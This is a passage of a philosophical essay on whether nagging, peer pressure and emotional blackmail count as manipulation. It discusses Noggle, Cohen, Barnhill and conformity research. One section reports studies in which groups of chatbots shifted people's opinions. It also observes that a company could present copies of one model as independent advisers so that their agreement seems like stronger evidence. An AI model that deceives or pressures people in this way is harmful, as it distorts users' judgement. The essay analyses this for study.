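The verdict also changes at odd places. If she were going to nag for only 16 evenings, the nagging would add up to 96, and a father who knew that refusing was the better option but gave in anyway would be making a mistake. With 17 evenings it adds up to 102, and giving in is no longer a mistake. So a teenager can avoid manipulating her father by being slightly more persistent. A victim who hands his wallet to an armed robber also does the sensible thing, but the robber is coercing him rather than manipulating him, and a seventeenth evening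 of nagging hardly amounts to coercion.

The passage of time has an equally strange effect. For the father in the original case, giving in on the first evening would be sensible. But if he holds out for five evenings, only 16 remain, and refusing becomes his best option, so giving in on the sixth would be a mistake. His daughter's behaviour would become manipulative partway through, although she had not changed it.

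**Denying that it is manipulation.** Noggle could accept that the daughter doesn't manipulate her father. The manager who offers overtime pay also changes her staff's options until working late is worth it, and nobody thinks she manipulates them. On this view, the father gives in because he thinks three weeks of quiet are worth it. The daughter may have treated him badly without manipulating him.

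But the comparison with overtime is not very close. The manager offers her staff something they didn't have before, while the daughter offers her father only the peace he would have had if she had left him alone. People also seem willing to call her manipulative without asking how he reached his decision. If he told a friend that he had thought it through and decided the peace was worth the price of the phone, the friend would probably still call her manipulative. Noggle can explain this by saying that nagging usually works through akrasia, so people call the whole tactic manipulative. That may be true, but it makes ordinary usage less reliable as evidence for his theory, which started from the observation that people call nagging manipulation.

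A parent who gives in may be making some other mistake. Real parents seldom know how long the nagging will last. A teenager who would give up after ten evenings can act as though she will never stop, and if her father believes it, she has tricked him. He may also forget that giving in teaches her that nagging works. With these figures, just five extra evenings of nagging about other things, a loss of 30, would make buying the phone the worse choice. Or he may be so irritated that he exaggerates how bad the next three weeks will be.

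Many parents who say they gave in for good reasons have probably made one of these mistakes, but a father could give in without making any of them. Suppose his daughter has always nagged when she promised to, and she leaves for university in three weeks, so he needn't worry that giving in will encourage her. He calmly adds up the evenings of nagging he would face and buys the phone. We have no reason to think he must be overlooking something unless we have already decided that manipulation requires a mistake.

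**Treating it as a trap.** Noggle's 2021 article on political manipulation distinguishes psychological manipulation, which changes someone's state of mind, from situational manipulation, which changes their circumstances. It illustrates both with a case from Joel Rudinow. A man named Smith asks a psychiatric clinic to admit him, and the admitting officer refuses. Smith says he will climb a water tower and make such a scene that the clinic will have to take him. Half an hour later he returns with police officers who have talked him down and recommend keeping him overnight. Smith has misled the police into thinking that he might kill himself. The admitting officer, who heard the plan in advance, isn't misled but now has no viable alternative to admitting him.

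Noggle suggests that psychological manipulation may be like a trick and situational manipulation like a trap. A trap removes options the target had, whereas a trick gets the target to choose one option without removing the others. The father who reasonably gives in resembles the admitting officer, because his daughter has removed the option of refusing peacefully.

This reply describes the case more convincingly than the other two, but it concedes a lot. If a trap is a kind of manipulation that needs no mistake, then there are two kinds of manipulation. If a trap is not really manipulation, this reply becomes the first one. In the same article, Noggle lists nagging among the "ordinary forms of psychological manipulation", so he would have to move some nagging to the other side of his own distinction, depending on how well the parent had reasoned.

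### Cohen's cases and the 2026 exchange

Cohen makes a similar objection with Barnhill's example of the partner who agrees to a camping trip rather than disappoint the children. He calls this a clear case of manipulative pressure, but he thinks the partner understands exactly what is happening and makes a rational, even wise, decision. Noggle could again call the situation a trap, but Cohen thinks there is no sharp line between influencing people and influencing their circumstances, and that excluding the second from manipulation goes against common usage.

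Timing can have the same effect as repetition. In another of Cohen's examples, a shrewd beggar follows a family into an expensive chocolate shop and approaches the father in front of his children, when he already has his hand in his pocket. The father often gives to charity. He prefers organisations to individuals but has nothing against helping someone he meets, and he wants to set his children an example. He gives, and doing so accords with his values. Cohen concludes that the beggar has manipulated him without making any of his mental states faulty.

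Noggle might answer that the chocolates only help the father to see the beggar's need in proportion, in which case the beggar is no more manipulative than a speaker who vividly describes starving children. That partly explains how the chocolates work, but it leaves out the embarrassment of refusing in front of the children, which the beggar has also arranged and which has nothing to do with his need. A teenager who asks for a phone while her generous grandmother is visiting uses the same method.

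Cohen also describes someone who keeps wavering between two options only because he finds it hard to make decisions. A friend knows that he will end up choosing *x*, which is the best choice by his own standards, and worries that the chance will pass. She rushes and prods him until, anxious and irritated, he shouts that he will choose *x*. Cohen considers this manipulation by pressure that involves neither a mistake nor akrasia. This case is weaker evidence than the camping trip. If the friend makes him more anxious than the deadline justifies, she has given him a faulty emotion, and the trickery account covers the case. If his anxiety fits the deadline, some people would say that she hurried him without manipulating him.

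Noggle locates the mistake in responding to an incentive out of proportion to its real size. Cohen's remaining objection is that two equally strong incentives can differ in whether they seem manipulative, as when one person offers money and another offers sex. Suppose the daughter, instead of nagging, offers to cook dinner tonight if her father agrees to buy the phone, and that an evening off is worth 40 to him. The pull is exactly as strong as before, and if he accepts against his better judgement, he makes the same mistake. Yet her offer looks much less manipulative than a week of nagging. Noggle could insist that tempting someone with an immediate reward is manipulative when it works like this, but that is less plausible for the offer of dinner than for some sales tactics.

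In the March 2026 revision of his encyclopedia entry on the ethics of manipulation, Noggle refers to Cohen's criticisms and says that it remains to be seen whether the claim about akrasia will prove convincing.

Noggle and Cohen continue the argument in an exchange that De Marco and Davies arranged in the *Journal of Practical Ethics*, where each presents his own view and then comments on the other's. Noggle's main article discusses four main elements of the Mistake Account, and Cohen responds in a commentary entitled *On Noggle's "Mistake Account"* (Journal of Practical Ethics, *Forthcoming Articles & Letters*, 2026). In his own main article, *How to Think about the Basic Moral Status of Manipulation*, Cohen (2026) asks what moral status manipulation has before anyone considers the details of a case.

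Cohen counts many harmless influences as manipulation, including small efforts to put nervous people at ease. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy quotes him as saying that it is "implausible to view manipulation as bad at its core". If he is right, there is little reason to expect that manipulation always involves something going wrong in the target's mind. Noggle replies that in ordinary conversation people usually call an influence manipulation partly to criticise it, and that a morally neutral definition misses this.

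But that reply does not help him with the father who gives in sensibly. People who call the daughter manipulative are criticising her for wearing her father down, whether or not he chose well.

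## Peer pressure: yielding to a true belief about what others will think

Ben is fifteen and doesn't smoke. At a party, three of his friends offer him a cigarette. When he says no, they keep holding out the packet and tell him not to be so boring. Ben expects them to think less of him if he refuses again, and he is right. He takes the cigarette.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy uses adolescents who press a friend to smoke as an example of influence with an obvious aim. The consequence of refusing is less obvious than it is with nagging. A father who won't buy his daughter a phone has to put up with her nagging only until she stops, but Ben's friends could think less of him all year, even if they ask only twice.

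### Which of Ben's mental states is faulty?

On the trickery account, Ben's friends manipulate him only if they try to induce a faulty belief, desire, emotion or pattern of attention. His belief about what they will think is true. He knows that smoking is bad for him. He is anxious about being left out, but that seems appropriate if they might leave him out. The remaining possible faults are that he wants their approval too much or pays too much attention to it.

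Many real cases are easier than Ben's because the pressure comes with guilt-tripping or deception. James Dunstan's thesis *Manipulation and Influence* (2023), which defends trickery as a complete account of manipulation, gives the example of Sarah, who is trying to drink less. Her friend Percy buys her drinks anyway and calls her ungrateful when she tries to decline. Sarah owes him no gratitude for drinks she didn't want, so if the accusation makes her feel guilty, Percy has guilt-tripped her. Friends can also deceive by exaggerating how much they would mind a refusal. Patricia Greenspan thinks that manipulation generally mixes pressure with deception, but Ben's friends neither accuse him of anything nor exaggerate.

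### Two reasons to go along with a group

In 1955, the psychologists Morton Deutsch and Harold Gerard distinguished two ways a group can influence someone. In informational influence, a person takes other people's views as evidence about what is true. In normative influence, a person complies to be accepted or to avoid rejection. The influence on Ben is informational if he reasons that cigarettes can't be so bad when all his friends smoke, and normative if he still thinks they are just as bad but doesn't want to be the odd one out.

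Informational influence fits the trickery account easily because it changes what someone believes about the matter, and the new belief may be false. Ben's friends would trick him if they hid their coughs and told him that smoking had never harmed them. But not all informational influence is trickery. If three friends agree that the last bus leaves at eleven, they have given him good evidence.

Normative influence also depends on a belief about how the group will react. The belief can be false, as when friends only pretend that they would mind. But Ben would have the same reason to give in if the belief were true, so normative influence does not need a false belief to work.

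### What Asch found

The two kinds of influence often occur together, and Ben might not know which one influenced him. The best-known study of conformity used a question so easy that other people's answers should hardly have mattered as evidence. In *Studies of Independence and Conformity*, the psychologist Solomon Asch (1956) asked male college students which of three lines was as long as a standard line. Students who answered alone were right more than 99 per cent of the time.

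In the main experiment, each of 123 students did the task in a group, usually with seven to nine others who were secretly working with Asch. They called out their answers in turn, and the real subject came next to last. On 12 of the 18 comparisons, the others all gave the same wrong answer, off by 0.75 to 1.75 inches. Asch had told them not to argue with the subject, look directly at him or act surprised at his answers. Even so, the subjects gave wrong answers on 36.8 per cent of those 12 comparisons.

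Asch interviewed the subjects afterwards and described their reasons in Scientific American (1955). Some had quickly concluded "I am wrong, they are right". Others took the disagreement as a sign of some defect in themselves that they had to hide. A few said they had gone along to avoid spoiling the experimenter's results, so they wanted to please him rather than the group.

In a 1951 report on earlier sessions, Asch had divided those who yielded into three groups. Very few came to see the lines as the majority described them. Most decided that their own eyes must be mistaken. The rest never doubted what they saw, but gave the wrong answer because they could not bear to seem different from the others or inferior to them. Asch's report does not support the suggestion in EBSCO's short reference article *Asch conformity experiments* that this last reason was the usual one.

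The trickery account explains the students who doubted their eyes, since the others had given them a false belief about the lines or their own eyesight. It is harder to apply to the students who knew the right answer but gave the wrong one. They had no false belief about the lines, so a group can evidently get people to say something they don't believe.

These students did mistakenly think that the others were answering honestly and might find them odd for disagreeing. In fact, the others were following a script. A defender of the trickery account could therefore say that Asch tricked all his subjects, including those who yielded knowingly. That is true, but these students' reason to yield didn't depend on the belief being false. They would have had the same reason if the others had sincerely misjudged the lines and really had thought less of anyone who disagreed, as Ben's friends would.

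Interviews are also weak evidence of why people did something. A student might be less embarrassed to say that he doubted his eyes than that he was afraid of looking foolish. *Quantifying compliance and acceptance through public and private social conformity* discusses the better method of comparing public answers with private ones. Someone who follows the group aloud but answers correctly in private has complied without being convinced. In the usual version of this test, though, being the only person who answers privately may change how the situation feels.

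### The 2023 replication and the effect of money

Asch's result has held up well. Axel Franzen and Sebastian Mader (2023), in *The power of social influence*, repeated the experiment with 210 people recruited at the University of Bern, each in a group with five confederates. On the six comparisons where the confederates were wrong, participants gave wrong answers 33 per cent of the time. An earlier analysis of 44 close replications found an average of 25 per cent.

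Franzen and Mader also paid about half of the participants one Swiss franc for each correct answer, and those participants had an error rate of 25 per cent. The payment helps to separate the two kinds of influence. It should make little difference to someone who believes the group is right, because she expects to earn the franc by agreeing, but someone who knows the right answer has to give up the franc to fit in. The lower error rate suggests that some of the unpaid participants had yielded knowingly, although the money may also have made people look more carefully.

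A 1996 experiment by Robert Baron and colleagues fits this explanation. They asked 90 people to identify figures they had seen, in the presence of two confederates who gave wrong answers. Offering money for accuracy cut conformity by about half, to 15 per cent, when the task was easy, but increased it when the task was hard. People who want to be right have good reason to rely on others only when they can't tell for themselves. However, the sample was small, and later studies of payment have had mixed results.

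Franzen and Mader then asked participants five political questions, which had no correct answers. When the confederates said that Swiss trade unions should have more power, 72 per cent of participants agreed, compared with 29 per cent when the confederates said the opposite. Across the five questions, the average difference was 38 percentage points. Since everyone answered aloud, it is hard to tell how many changed their minds and how many just repeated the group's answer.

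### Does Ben give approval too much weight?

A defender of the trickery account can accept all of this and still argue that Ben cares too much about his friends' approval. With three people watching him and a packet in front of him, Ben may think so much about his friends that he forgets about his health. This is the defender's best reply, and it is probably true of much peer pressure, since many adults remember doing foolish things to impress people they no longer know.

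The reply depends on a standard for how much approval should matter. On Noggle's early view, the standard is the influencer's own. But Ben's friends may sincerely think fitting in is worth a cigarette, in which case, by their standard, they are not trying to make him care too much about approval.

Whether Ben's smoking involves a fault by his own standard depends on what he believes. If he believes he ought to refuse and smokes anyway, he acts akratically, or against his own judgement, and Noggle's later theory covers the case. If he believes keeping his friends is worth smoking one cigarette, his desire agrees with his judgement, and there is no fault by that standard.

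An objective standard would have to specify how much a fifteen-year-old should care about his friends' opinion, which surely depends on what he stands to lose. If they would tease him for five minutes, smoking to avoid it seems silly. If they are his only friends at a new school and would stop speaking to him, one cigarette may be the lesser harm, however badly they are treating him. It is hard to see why the friends would be manipulating him in the first case but not in the second, where they press him harder.

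The attention version has a similar difficulty. The friends' disapproval is a consequence of refusing, so it is relevant to Ben's choice, unlike the lay-offs that Jack brought up to distract Jill. Ben can pay too much attention to it, but to judge whether he does, we need to know how much attention would be right.

#### Is there evidence of the fault besides the yielding?

The fact that Ben smoked does not by itself show that he gave approval too much weight. If yielding were enough to prove that fault, the trickery account would fit every successful case of peer pressure, whatever was going on in the target's mind.

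Suppose instead that Ben already smokes, and his friends tell him they will think less of him unless he stops. He cares about their approval as much as before, so he quits. Few people would say that he now cares about it too much. If we call his desire excessive only when it leads him to smoke, we are judging the desire by the choice. A defender could say that the desire is excessive in both cases and happens to do some good in the second. That is consistent, but the defender then needs some reason other than Ben's choice to call the desire excessive.

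Such evidence could come from what Ben says before and after the party. He might say that afternoon that he doesn't care what these three think of him, suddenly care a great deal at the party, and be unable to understand why the next morning. That would be good reason to think the pressure distorted his desires for an evening. But he might instead say beforehand that he would rather smoke one cigarette than be the only one who refused, act on that view, and still hold it a week later. If he has the facts right, we can't point to anything the pressure distorted, and the case raises the same problem as the father who sensibly gives in to nagging.

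Or Ben may always have been too eager to please. In that case his desire to please is faulty, but his friends did not cause the fault. Under Noggle's 1996 definition, friends who take advantage of his eagerness without trying to increase it are not manipulating him.

The experiments offer limited support for the reply. If people yielded because they cared too much about approval, those who care about it most should yield most often. Franzen and Mader measured their participants' need for approval with a ten-item questionnaire and found no significant relation to conformity overall, though they found a small one among women. They acknowledge that their personality measures may not have been good enough, and a group could also make someone crave approval for a few minutes even if he doesn't usually. Still, Asch had told his confederates not to stare or argue, so his subjects yielded without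 anyone openly disapproving.

### When the group consists of chatbots

Groups of chatbots make a useful comparison because their approval seems to matter much less than friends' approval. Earlier experiments with robots produced mixed results. *When AI Gets Persuaded, Humans Follow* (2025) describes one in which children conformed to a group of robots while adults tended to resist.

Song, Tan and colleagues (2024), in *Multi-Agents are Social Groups*, had 93 adults discuss self-driving cars and violent video games with one, three or five chatbots. The arguments were the same in each case, and groups of chatbots took turns presenting them. When the chatbots disagreed with the participant, groups of three shifted opinions towards their side by an average of 0.51 points on a six-point scale. With one chatbot, opinions moved 0.16 points the other way. Five chatbots did not produce a significantly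 larger shift than one, perhaps because some people resented the pressure and resisted.

Participants also rated how much they had felt they had to agree. When the chatbots disagreed with them, the average on a seven-point scale was 2.9 with one chatbot and 3.8 with either three or five. In written answers, 3 per cent of participants with one chatbot, 12 per cent with three and 20 per cent with five said they had felt pressure. One participant compared the chatbots to "a high school clique that I wasn't a part of". Ratings of informational influence did not differ significantly, so Song and colleagues conclude that the additional chatbots worked by normative influence. They suggest that people see several chatbots as drawing on the same data, in which case agreement among them adds little evidence.

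That conclusion is less certain than the finding that opinions shifted. One of the questions meant to measure informational influence was whether the chatbots' opinion had influenced the participant's decision, but someone who gave in to pressure could also answer yes. The chatbot that hosted the discussion also pointed out when the others agreed, and two participants said this made them feel left out.

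With questions that had right answers, Tsuchiya and Baba (2026), in *More Isn't Always Better*, found more signs of informational influence. Their 348 participants predicted people's incomes, whether defendants would reoffend, and whether people on speed dates would want to meet again. They then saw predictions from AI advisers, each of which was right 70 per cent of the time, and could change their answers. Going from one adviser to three or five did not consistently make people more likely to switch. Unanimity did. With three advisers, participants who had first disagreed with the majority switched this often:

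| Task | All three advisers agree | Two against one |
|---|---|---|
| Income | 84% | 44% |
| Reoffending | 56% | 28% |
| Speed dating | 63% | 35% |

Participants reported little pressure, averaging between 1.1 and 1.6 on a scale from 0 to 6. They did not switch significantly more often when the advisers had faces, names and a conversational tone, though one might expect them to if they wanted the advisers' approval. One participant wrote that "the majority seemed more correct, so I followed it". A few did describe feeling pressured, so Tsuchiya and Baba do not rule out normative influence.

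The type of question may explain much of the difference between the two studies. Lee and Lee (2026), in *Multi-Agent Consensus as a Cognitive Bias Trigger in Human-AI Interaction*, gave 127 people both factual questions and questions of value. Three chatbots that all opposed the participant changed opinions quickly on the factual questions, but had smaller and less consistent effects on the questions of value. Some participants found the chatbots repetitive or scripted, suspected coordinated pressure and held to their original views more firmly.

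A single AI voice can also be persuasive if it gives reasons. In *A phenomenon of AI-conformity*, Venerina, Koch and colleagues (2026) had 165 people answer moral dilemmas alone, in a group with six human confederates who all gave the same answers, or after hearing a simulated AI. When the AI briefly explained its choices, it influenced answers about as much as the human group did, but it had much less influence when it only announced them. Its approval mattered equally in both cases, so the explanations probably made the difference.

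The trickery account fits chatbots more easily than it fits Ben's friends. A company could run five copies of one model and present them as independent advisers. Anyone who took their agreement as five separate opinions would have a false belief about the evidence. Tsuchiya and Baba's advisers did differ from one another, so their agreement was some evidence, but people still relied on it too much. In the income task, participants who had started with the right answer kept it only 21 per cent of the time when all three advisers were wrong, compared with 60 per cent when just two were.

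Even the normative influence in Song and colleagues' experiment may involve a faulty state. The participant who felt shut out of a clique risked nothing by disagreeing, since the chatbots could not gossip about her or leave her out of anything after the session ended. If she had given in to avoid being an outsider, she would have been responding to a risk that didn't exist, unlike Ben, whose friends really can leave him out.

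## Emotional blackmail: threats that fall short of coercion

Leah wants to go out with her colleagues on Friday, but her partner Tom would rather she stayed at home. He tells her that if she goes, he won't speak to her for a week. Leah believes him and dreads the silence, so she stays in.

Emotional blackmail is a threat to sulk, withdraw affection or end a relationship unless the other person complies. A nagging teenager has to make herself a nuisance before she gets her way, but Tom may never have to sulk, because the threat can be enough. Tom also says what will happen if he is refused, whereas Ben's friends left him to guess what they would think.

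The term "emotional blackmail" goes back at least to 1947, when an article on classroom discipline used it for one way of controlling pupils. The American therapist Susan Forward popularised it with a self-help book in 1997. The publisher of the Spanish edition, *Chantaje emocional*, describes emotional blackmail as a powerful form of manipulation in which people threaten to punish those close to them if they don't get their way. According to Publishers Weekly's review, *Emotional Blackmail* (1997), the book's acronym for the feelings such people use is "FOG", for fear, obligation and guilt.

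Obligation and guilt also drive guilt trips, and one of the publisher's examples, "After all I've done for you…", is a typical one. Philosophers usually use "emotional blackmail" more narrowly to mean the threat itself, which can work on someone who feels neither obliged nor guilty. Noggle includes emotional blackmail among the ordinary forms of manipulation that his Mistake Account has to explain.

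### The scale of pressure

Tom hasn't forced Leah to stay in, but he hasn't persuaded her either, since his only argument against going out is what he will do if she goes. What he has done seems to fall somewhere in between. If rational persuasion puts no pressure on people and coercion puts a great deal on them, perhaps manipulation puts a moderate amount on them.

Faden, Beauchamp and King make an argument of this kind about a patient who takes a drug so as not to upset his doctor. They place him between a patient whose doctor convinces him that he needs the drug and one whose doctor coerces him. In the passage quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, he finds it "awkward and difficult" to refuse, but would find it "overwhelmingly difficult" if the doctor had coerced him. They attribute much of the pressure to the doctor's role and authority, so a neighbour who was just as upset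 would presumably put less pressure on him.

Joel Feinberg's 1989 scale has more steps, running from outright compulsion through coercion to manipulation, then persuasion, enticement and simple requests. He draws the line between forcing people to act and merely getting them to act somewhere among manipulation and persuasion. So on his scale, some manipulation may force people to act even though it is milder than coercion.

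Michael Kligman and Charles Culver, writing in 1992, say influence becomes manipulative when the influencer stops trying to convince the target in good faith and instead puts calculated pressure on whatever features of the target's motivation he thinks he can work on. Manipulation becomes coercion when the incentives are so strong that it would be "unreasonable to expect any rational person not to so act". Marcia Baron, in her 2003 paper on manipulativeness, distinguishes the two more simply. She thinks a manipulative threat differs from a coercive one "mainly just in the degree of resistibility".

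These authors agree that coercion is harder to resist than manipulation, but they disagree about whose difficulty counts. Suppose Leah's father walked out when she was a child, and Tom's threat of a week of silence terrifies her. If a threat is coercive when the target finds it overwhelmingly difficult to refuse, Tom may have coerced her. By Kligman and Culver's test he has not, because most rational people could put up with a week of silence. An advantage of their test is that nobody counts as a coercer just because the target turns out to be unusually fragile. But under the same test, an influencer who chose the threat because they knew the target was that fragile doesn't count as a coercer either.

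Allen Wood draws the line differently. In his view, people are coerced into a choice if they make it because they have no acceptable alternative. Dunstan builds on this by arguing that coercion makes an option unacceptable, whereas manipulative pressure only makes it less acceptable. He adds that what is acceptable varies from person to person. A small scar on the face might be unthinkable to someone vain but hardly matter to someone with facial tattoos. An effective influencer therefore fits the threat to the target, and partners usually know each other well enough to do this.

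### Cohen's case against the scale

Cohen thinks the scale explains little about manipulation, partly because much manipulation involves no pressure. For example, someone can mention an option first to make people more likely to choose it. This objection doesn't affect philosophers who hold only that some manipulation is pressure. Cohen's other objection is more serious for them, because it concerns cases that do involve pressure but that the scale still seems to put in the wrong order.

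Cohen imagines two encounters in an alley. In one, a gang member says he likes your shoes and will beat you up unless you hand them over. In the other, a rich man who enjoys toying with people makes you a genuine offer of a million dollars for them. You might well find the million dollars harder to resist than the threat of a beating. Yet people normally regard the threat as coercion and, Cohen says, the offer as manipulation. They would also think that you had validly consented to give your shoes to the rich man but not to the gang member.

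His next pair of examples has the same structure. A warning that you risk arrest for doing something illustrates the state's coercive power, but a teenager may feel much more pressure when the girl he has a crush on says she'll think he is really cool if he does it.

Both pairs compare a threat with an offer. Carrying out a threat leaves people worse off than if the influencer had left them alone, whereas the rich man leaves you with either everything you had before or a million dollars. It isn't clear that he manipulates you. He may be treating you as a toy, but a million dollars is far more than a pair of shoes is worth. A defender of the scale could therefore use it only for threats and deal with offers separately.

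That defence doesn't work against another of Cohen's comparisons, which involves two losses. Losing someone's encouragement can hurt as much as losing welfare payments, or more, but a threat to withdraw encouragement is more likely to seem manipulative, and a threat to withdraw welfare payments is more likely to seem coercive. Wood's definition suggests that this is because most people can get by without encouragement, however much they miss it, but not without money for food and rent. If this is right, whether a threat is coercive depends less on how strongly people feel the pressure than on how bad their remaining options are.

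Cohen also points out that philosophers have used two tests for the border with coercion. One is whether the target could resist, and the other is whether responsibility for the choice has shifted to the influencer. The two can give different results. Suppose Leah had promised a colleague a lift home on Friday. Tom's threat might be more than Leah can resist, yet the colleague may still think, with some justification, that Leah let her down.

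Cohen's closest example to Tom and Leah is the sentence "If you don't accept that job offer, I will leave you!" Cohen thinks it can be rational persuasion, manipulation or coercion. The speaker may be reminding a partner of the consequences of refusing, exerting pressure, or making an outright threat. Which it is depends on how the two people judge each other's intentions, seriousness, vulnerability and commitment.

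A defender of the scale could answer that it ranks amounts of pressure, not sentences, so the same sentence can rank higher in one relationship than in another. This may explain how the manipulative version differs from the coercive one, but not how persuasion differs from manipulation. Suppose the speaker is tired of living in debt and has already decided to leave if nothing changes. The partner may then be under more pressure than if the speaker were only trying to win an argument, because the speaker really will go. Yet the speaker who has decided to leave seems to be giving the partner information he or she needs, while the speaker who only wants to win seems to be using the relationship as a weapon.

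The scale still works for comparing threats of the same kind. If Tom threatens to be silent for an evening, then to be silent for a week, and then to leave, he moves closer to coercion each time. If Leah would also lose her home or her right to stay in the country, his threat to leave is probably coercive. But the scale is a poor guide to where manipulation begins. Dunstan considers a threat to pour someone's tea down the drain, which most people would hardly call a threat. He is inclined to count it as manipulation if it changes what the target does, since in an abusive relationship the lost tea may signal the argument that will follow.

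### Sincere threats and bluffs

The strength of Tom's threat also depends on whether he will carry it out. Suppose, with invented figures, that the evening out is worth 30 to Leah and a week of sulking is worth −50. If Tom is certain to sulk, going out leaves her 20 worse off than staying in, so it is reasonable for her to yield, as it was for the father who correctly expected 21 more evenings of nagging.

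Now suppose the chance that Tom will sulk is only 40 per cent. Her expected loss from going out is 40 per cent of 50, or 20, so going out is worth 10 more to her than staying in. If Tom leads her to think that he is certain to sulk, she stays in because of a false belief. Staying in is better for her when the chance of a sulk is above 60 per cent, since 60 per cent of 50 is 30.

| True chance of a sulk | Chance Leah believes | True value of going out, compared with staying in | Why she stays in |
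|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 100% | −20 | The sulk would cost more than the evening is worth |
| 70% | 100% | −5 | Same reason; the exaggeration makes no difference |
| 40% | 100% | +10 | She has a false belief |
| 40% | 40% | +10 | She acts against her own judgement |

Tom can use the same words and tone in all four cases. In the first, he only pressures Leah. The second is hard to classify, because he tries to trick her but would have got his way by telling the truth. In the third, he tricks her, and the trickery account covers this as easily as any other lie. In the fourth, Leah knows that Tom often fails to follow through and thinks she ought to go, but she can't face the risk of a row that evening. Under Noggle's Mistake Account, that is manipulation too.

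Leah's belief can be false even if Tom isn't bluffing. He may fully intend to sulk for a week and then get over it by Sunday. If each day of sulking is equally bad, two days would count about 14 against the evening, so the evening would have been worth it. If Tom were bluffing, he could give her the same false belief, but he would be doing it on purpose. Noggle's early view goes by the influencer's own standards, so Tom is trying to trick her only if he is bluffing.

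A threat like Tom's may be a bluff. Once Leah has gone out, sulking can't bring the evening back, and a week of silence is unpleasant for Tom too. If he made the threat only to keep her at home, he has little reason to carry it out, except to make his next threat more believable. But people don't usually sulk out of calculation. If Tom really is hurt, he may sulk even if it does him no good. Leah knows this, so she may believe him.

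Threats to leave can work even if the target thinks they are probably empty. Suppose Leah would be worse off by 1,000 if she lost Tom. A chance of just over 3 per cent that he would leave is enough to outweigh the evening, so it could be sensible for her to stay in even if she thinks he is almost certainly bluffing. But if the true chance is 1 per cent and she puts it at 5 per cent, she stays in only because of that small mistake. Nobody, probably including Tom, knows the true chance that accurately. So although pressure and trickery are different in principle, it can be impossible in practice to tell which of them worked when the threatened loss is very large.

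### Threatening what one is free to do

Tom has no obligation to stay with Leah, because people may end friendships and relationships for almost any reason. If he may leave, and may tell her that he is going to, it is puzzling that saying so to keep her at home is wrong. Ordinary blackmail raises a similar puzzle. It is usually legal to reveal that a neighbour is having an affair, and legal to ask him for money, but it is a crime to demand money for keeping quiet.

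One solution is that Tom is not as free as he seems. Patricia Greenspan suggests that immoral manipulation violates the terms of the relationship between the two people, and that these terms vary between relationships. Partners who live together plausibly owe each other ordinary civility, so a week of silence as a punishment would violate their terms, while a colleague could stop chatting to Leah without violating any. This explains what is wrong with threatening to sulk better than what is wrong with threatening to leave, because few people think that a relationship obliges anyone to stay in it.

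Philosophers disagree about whether entitlement matters to coercion. *Of Theories of Coercion, Two Axes, and The Importance of the Coercer* calls an account of coercion "moralized" if it requires a prior moral judgement to decide whether someone has coerced, and "non-moralized" if it doesn't. On Alan Wertheimer's moralized account, a proposal is coercive only if it leaves the target no reasonable choice but to accept and accepting leaves her worse off than she has a right to be in relation to the proposer.

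On Wertheimer's view, Tom probably can't coerce Leah by threatening to leave, even if she would do anything to keep him. She has no right to his company, so giving up an evening to keep it leaves her no worse off than she has a right to be in relation to him. On a non-moralized account, he might coerce her if her other options were bad enough, whatever his rights. Neither account settles whether he manipulates her. If a threat isn't coercive because the influencer is entitled to carry it out, it may still be manipulative pressure.

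Perhaps the problem is what Tom uses his freedom for. A friend who says, "I can't stay friends with you if you keep driving drunk," also threatens to end a relationship, but few people would object. The drunk driving is her reason for ending the friendship, and she would want to end it even if she knew her warning would have no effect. Tom doesn't want to leave Leah over an evening with her colleagues, and he mentions leaving only because it may keep her at home.

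Claudia Mills writes that a manipulator is interested in reasons "not as logical justifiers but as causal ...". This fits Tom, who picks the consequence that will move Leah, whether or not it relates to his objection to her going out.

This test misses some objectionable threats. A jealous partner might sincerely be unwilling to live with anyone who goes out without him. If he tells Leah so, he isn't making the threat merely to pressure her, because he really would leave. His terms are unreasonable, and many people would call him controlling, but it is less clear that he is manipulative. He resembles the father who sincerely believes that a good daughter never frightens her parents.

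Threats to leave are also difficult for Sophie Gibert's view that wrongful manipulation is wrong only because it infringes some right that isn't specifically about manipulation. Leah has a right to go out, but Tom's threat to leave doesn't stop her, and she has no right that he stay. If he wrongs her, Gibert needs to find another right that he infringes, such as a right against certain uses of intimacy. That right would need a justification other than the wish to condemn cases like Tom's.

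### Does the threat change the situation or the mind?

Mills distinguishes between changing, or proposing to change, the external features of someone's choice and altering how that person sees or feels about it. She reserves "manipulation" for some influences of the second kind. If Tom's threat is sincere, it belongs to the first kind, because before he spoke Leah could go out on Friday and come home to a normal week, and now she can't. So on Mills's view he hasn't manipulated her, however badly he has behaved.

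A bluff is harder to classify because Tom proposes to change Leah's situation but changes only her beliefs about it. If the proposal counts as changing her situation, then bluffs, like sincere threats, aren't manipulation. That would be strange for a view that treats manipulation as offering bad reasons disguised as good ones. It seems better to say that Tom's bluff changes her mind by pretending to change her situation.

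The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy questions whether the distinction classifies sincere threats correctly either. In Shakespeare's *Othello*, Iago drops a handkerchief where it will make Othello suspicious of his wife. By Mills's criteria, Iago acts on Othello's mind, whereas someone who threatens to withdraw his friendship acts on the target's situation. Yet the threat seems to interfere with the target's psychology at least as directly as the handkerchief does.

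Barnhill distinguishes differently between manipulating a person and manipulating a situation. On her account, an influencer manipulates a person by getting them to respond in a way that falls short of some ideal, whether directly or by changing their surroundings. A seller who bakes cookies before an open house manipulates the buyers, because the smell makes them keener on the house than they should be. But in the camping-trip case, the influencer wants the ideal response, so Barnhill calls that manipulating the situation.

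Barnhill's version correctly classifies Iago as manipulating Othello, since Othello's suspicion is unwarranted. It also distinguishes Tom's bluff from his sincere threat. If he bluffs successfully, he manipulates Leah, but if he is certain to sulk and she sensibly stays in, he manipulates the situation. But as with nagging, whether Tom manipulates Leah can depend on how well she reasons, even if he does the same thing each time.

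Dunstan recognises both kinds of influence but sets pressure aside. He imagines someone who turns up the heating in their favourite library room whenever they leave, so that other people will avoid it. Locking the door would have much the same result. Dunstan finds this sort of influence "almost indistinguishable from any other influence", only more effective. He grants that it deserves to be called manipulation, but he regards the true concept as influence that engages with people's beliefs, desires and emotions.

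The library is a poor model for Tom's threat, though. The heat would bother almost anyone who came in, but a week of Tom's silence would hurt Leah only because she cares about him. He has to know roughly how much she cares before he can use that. According to Cohen, one difference between manipulation and coercion is that people can coerce almost mindlessly, with brute force or a crude threat, while a manipulator needs to know something about what moves the target. This may be why people class emotional blackmail with manipulation even when it involves no lie and the target makes no mistake. But a kidnapper also relies on knowing that parents love their child, and nobody would call a ransom demand mere manipulation, so knowledge of the target's feelings isn't enough to distinguish manipulation from coercion.

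## Pluralist accounts: either/or definitions and clusters of features

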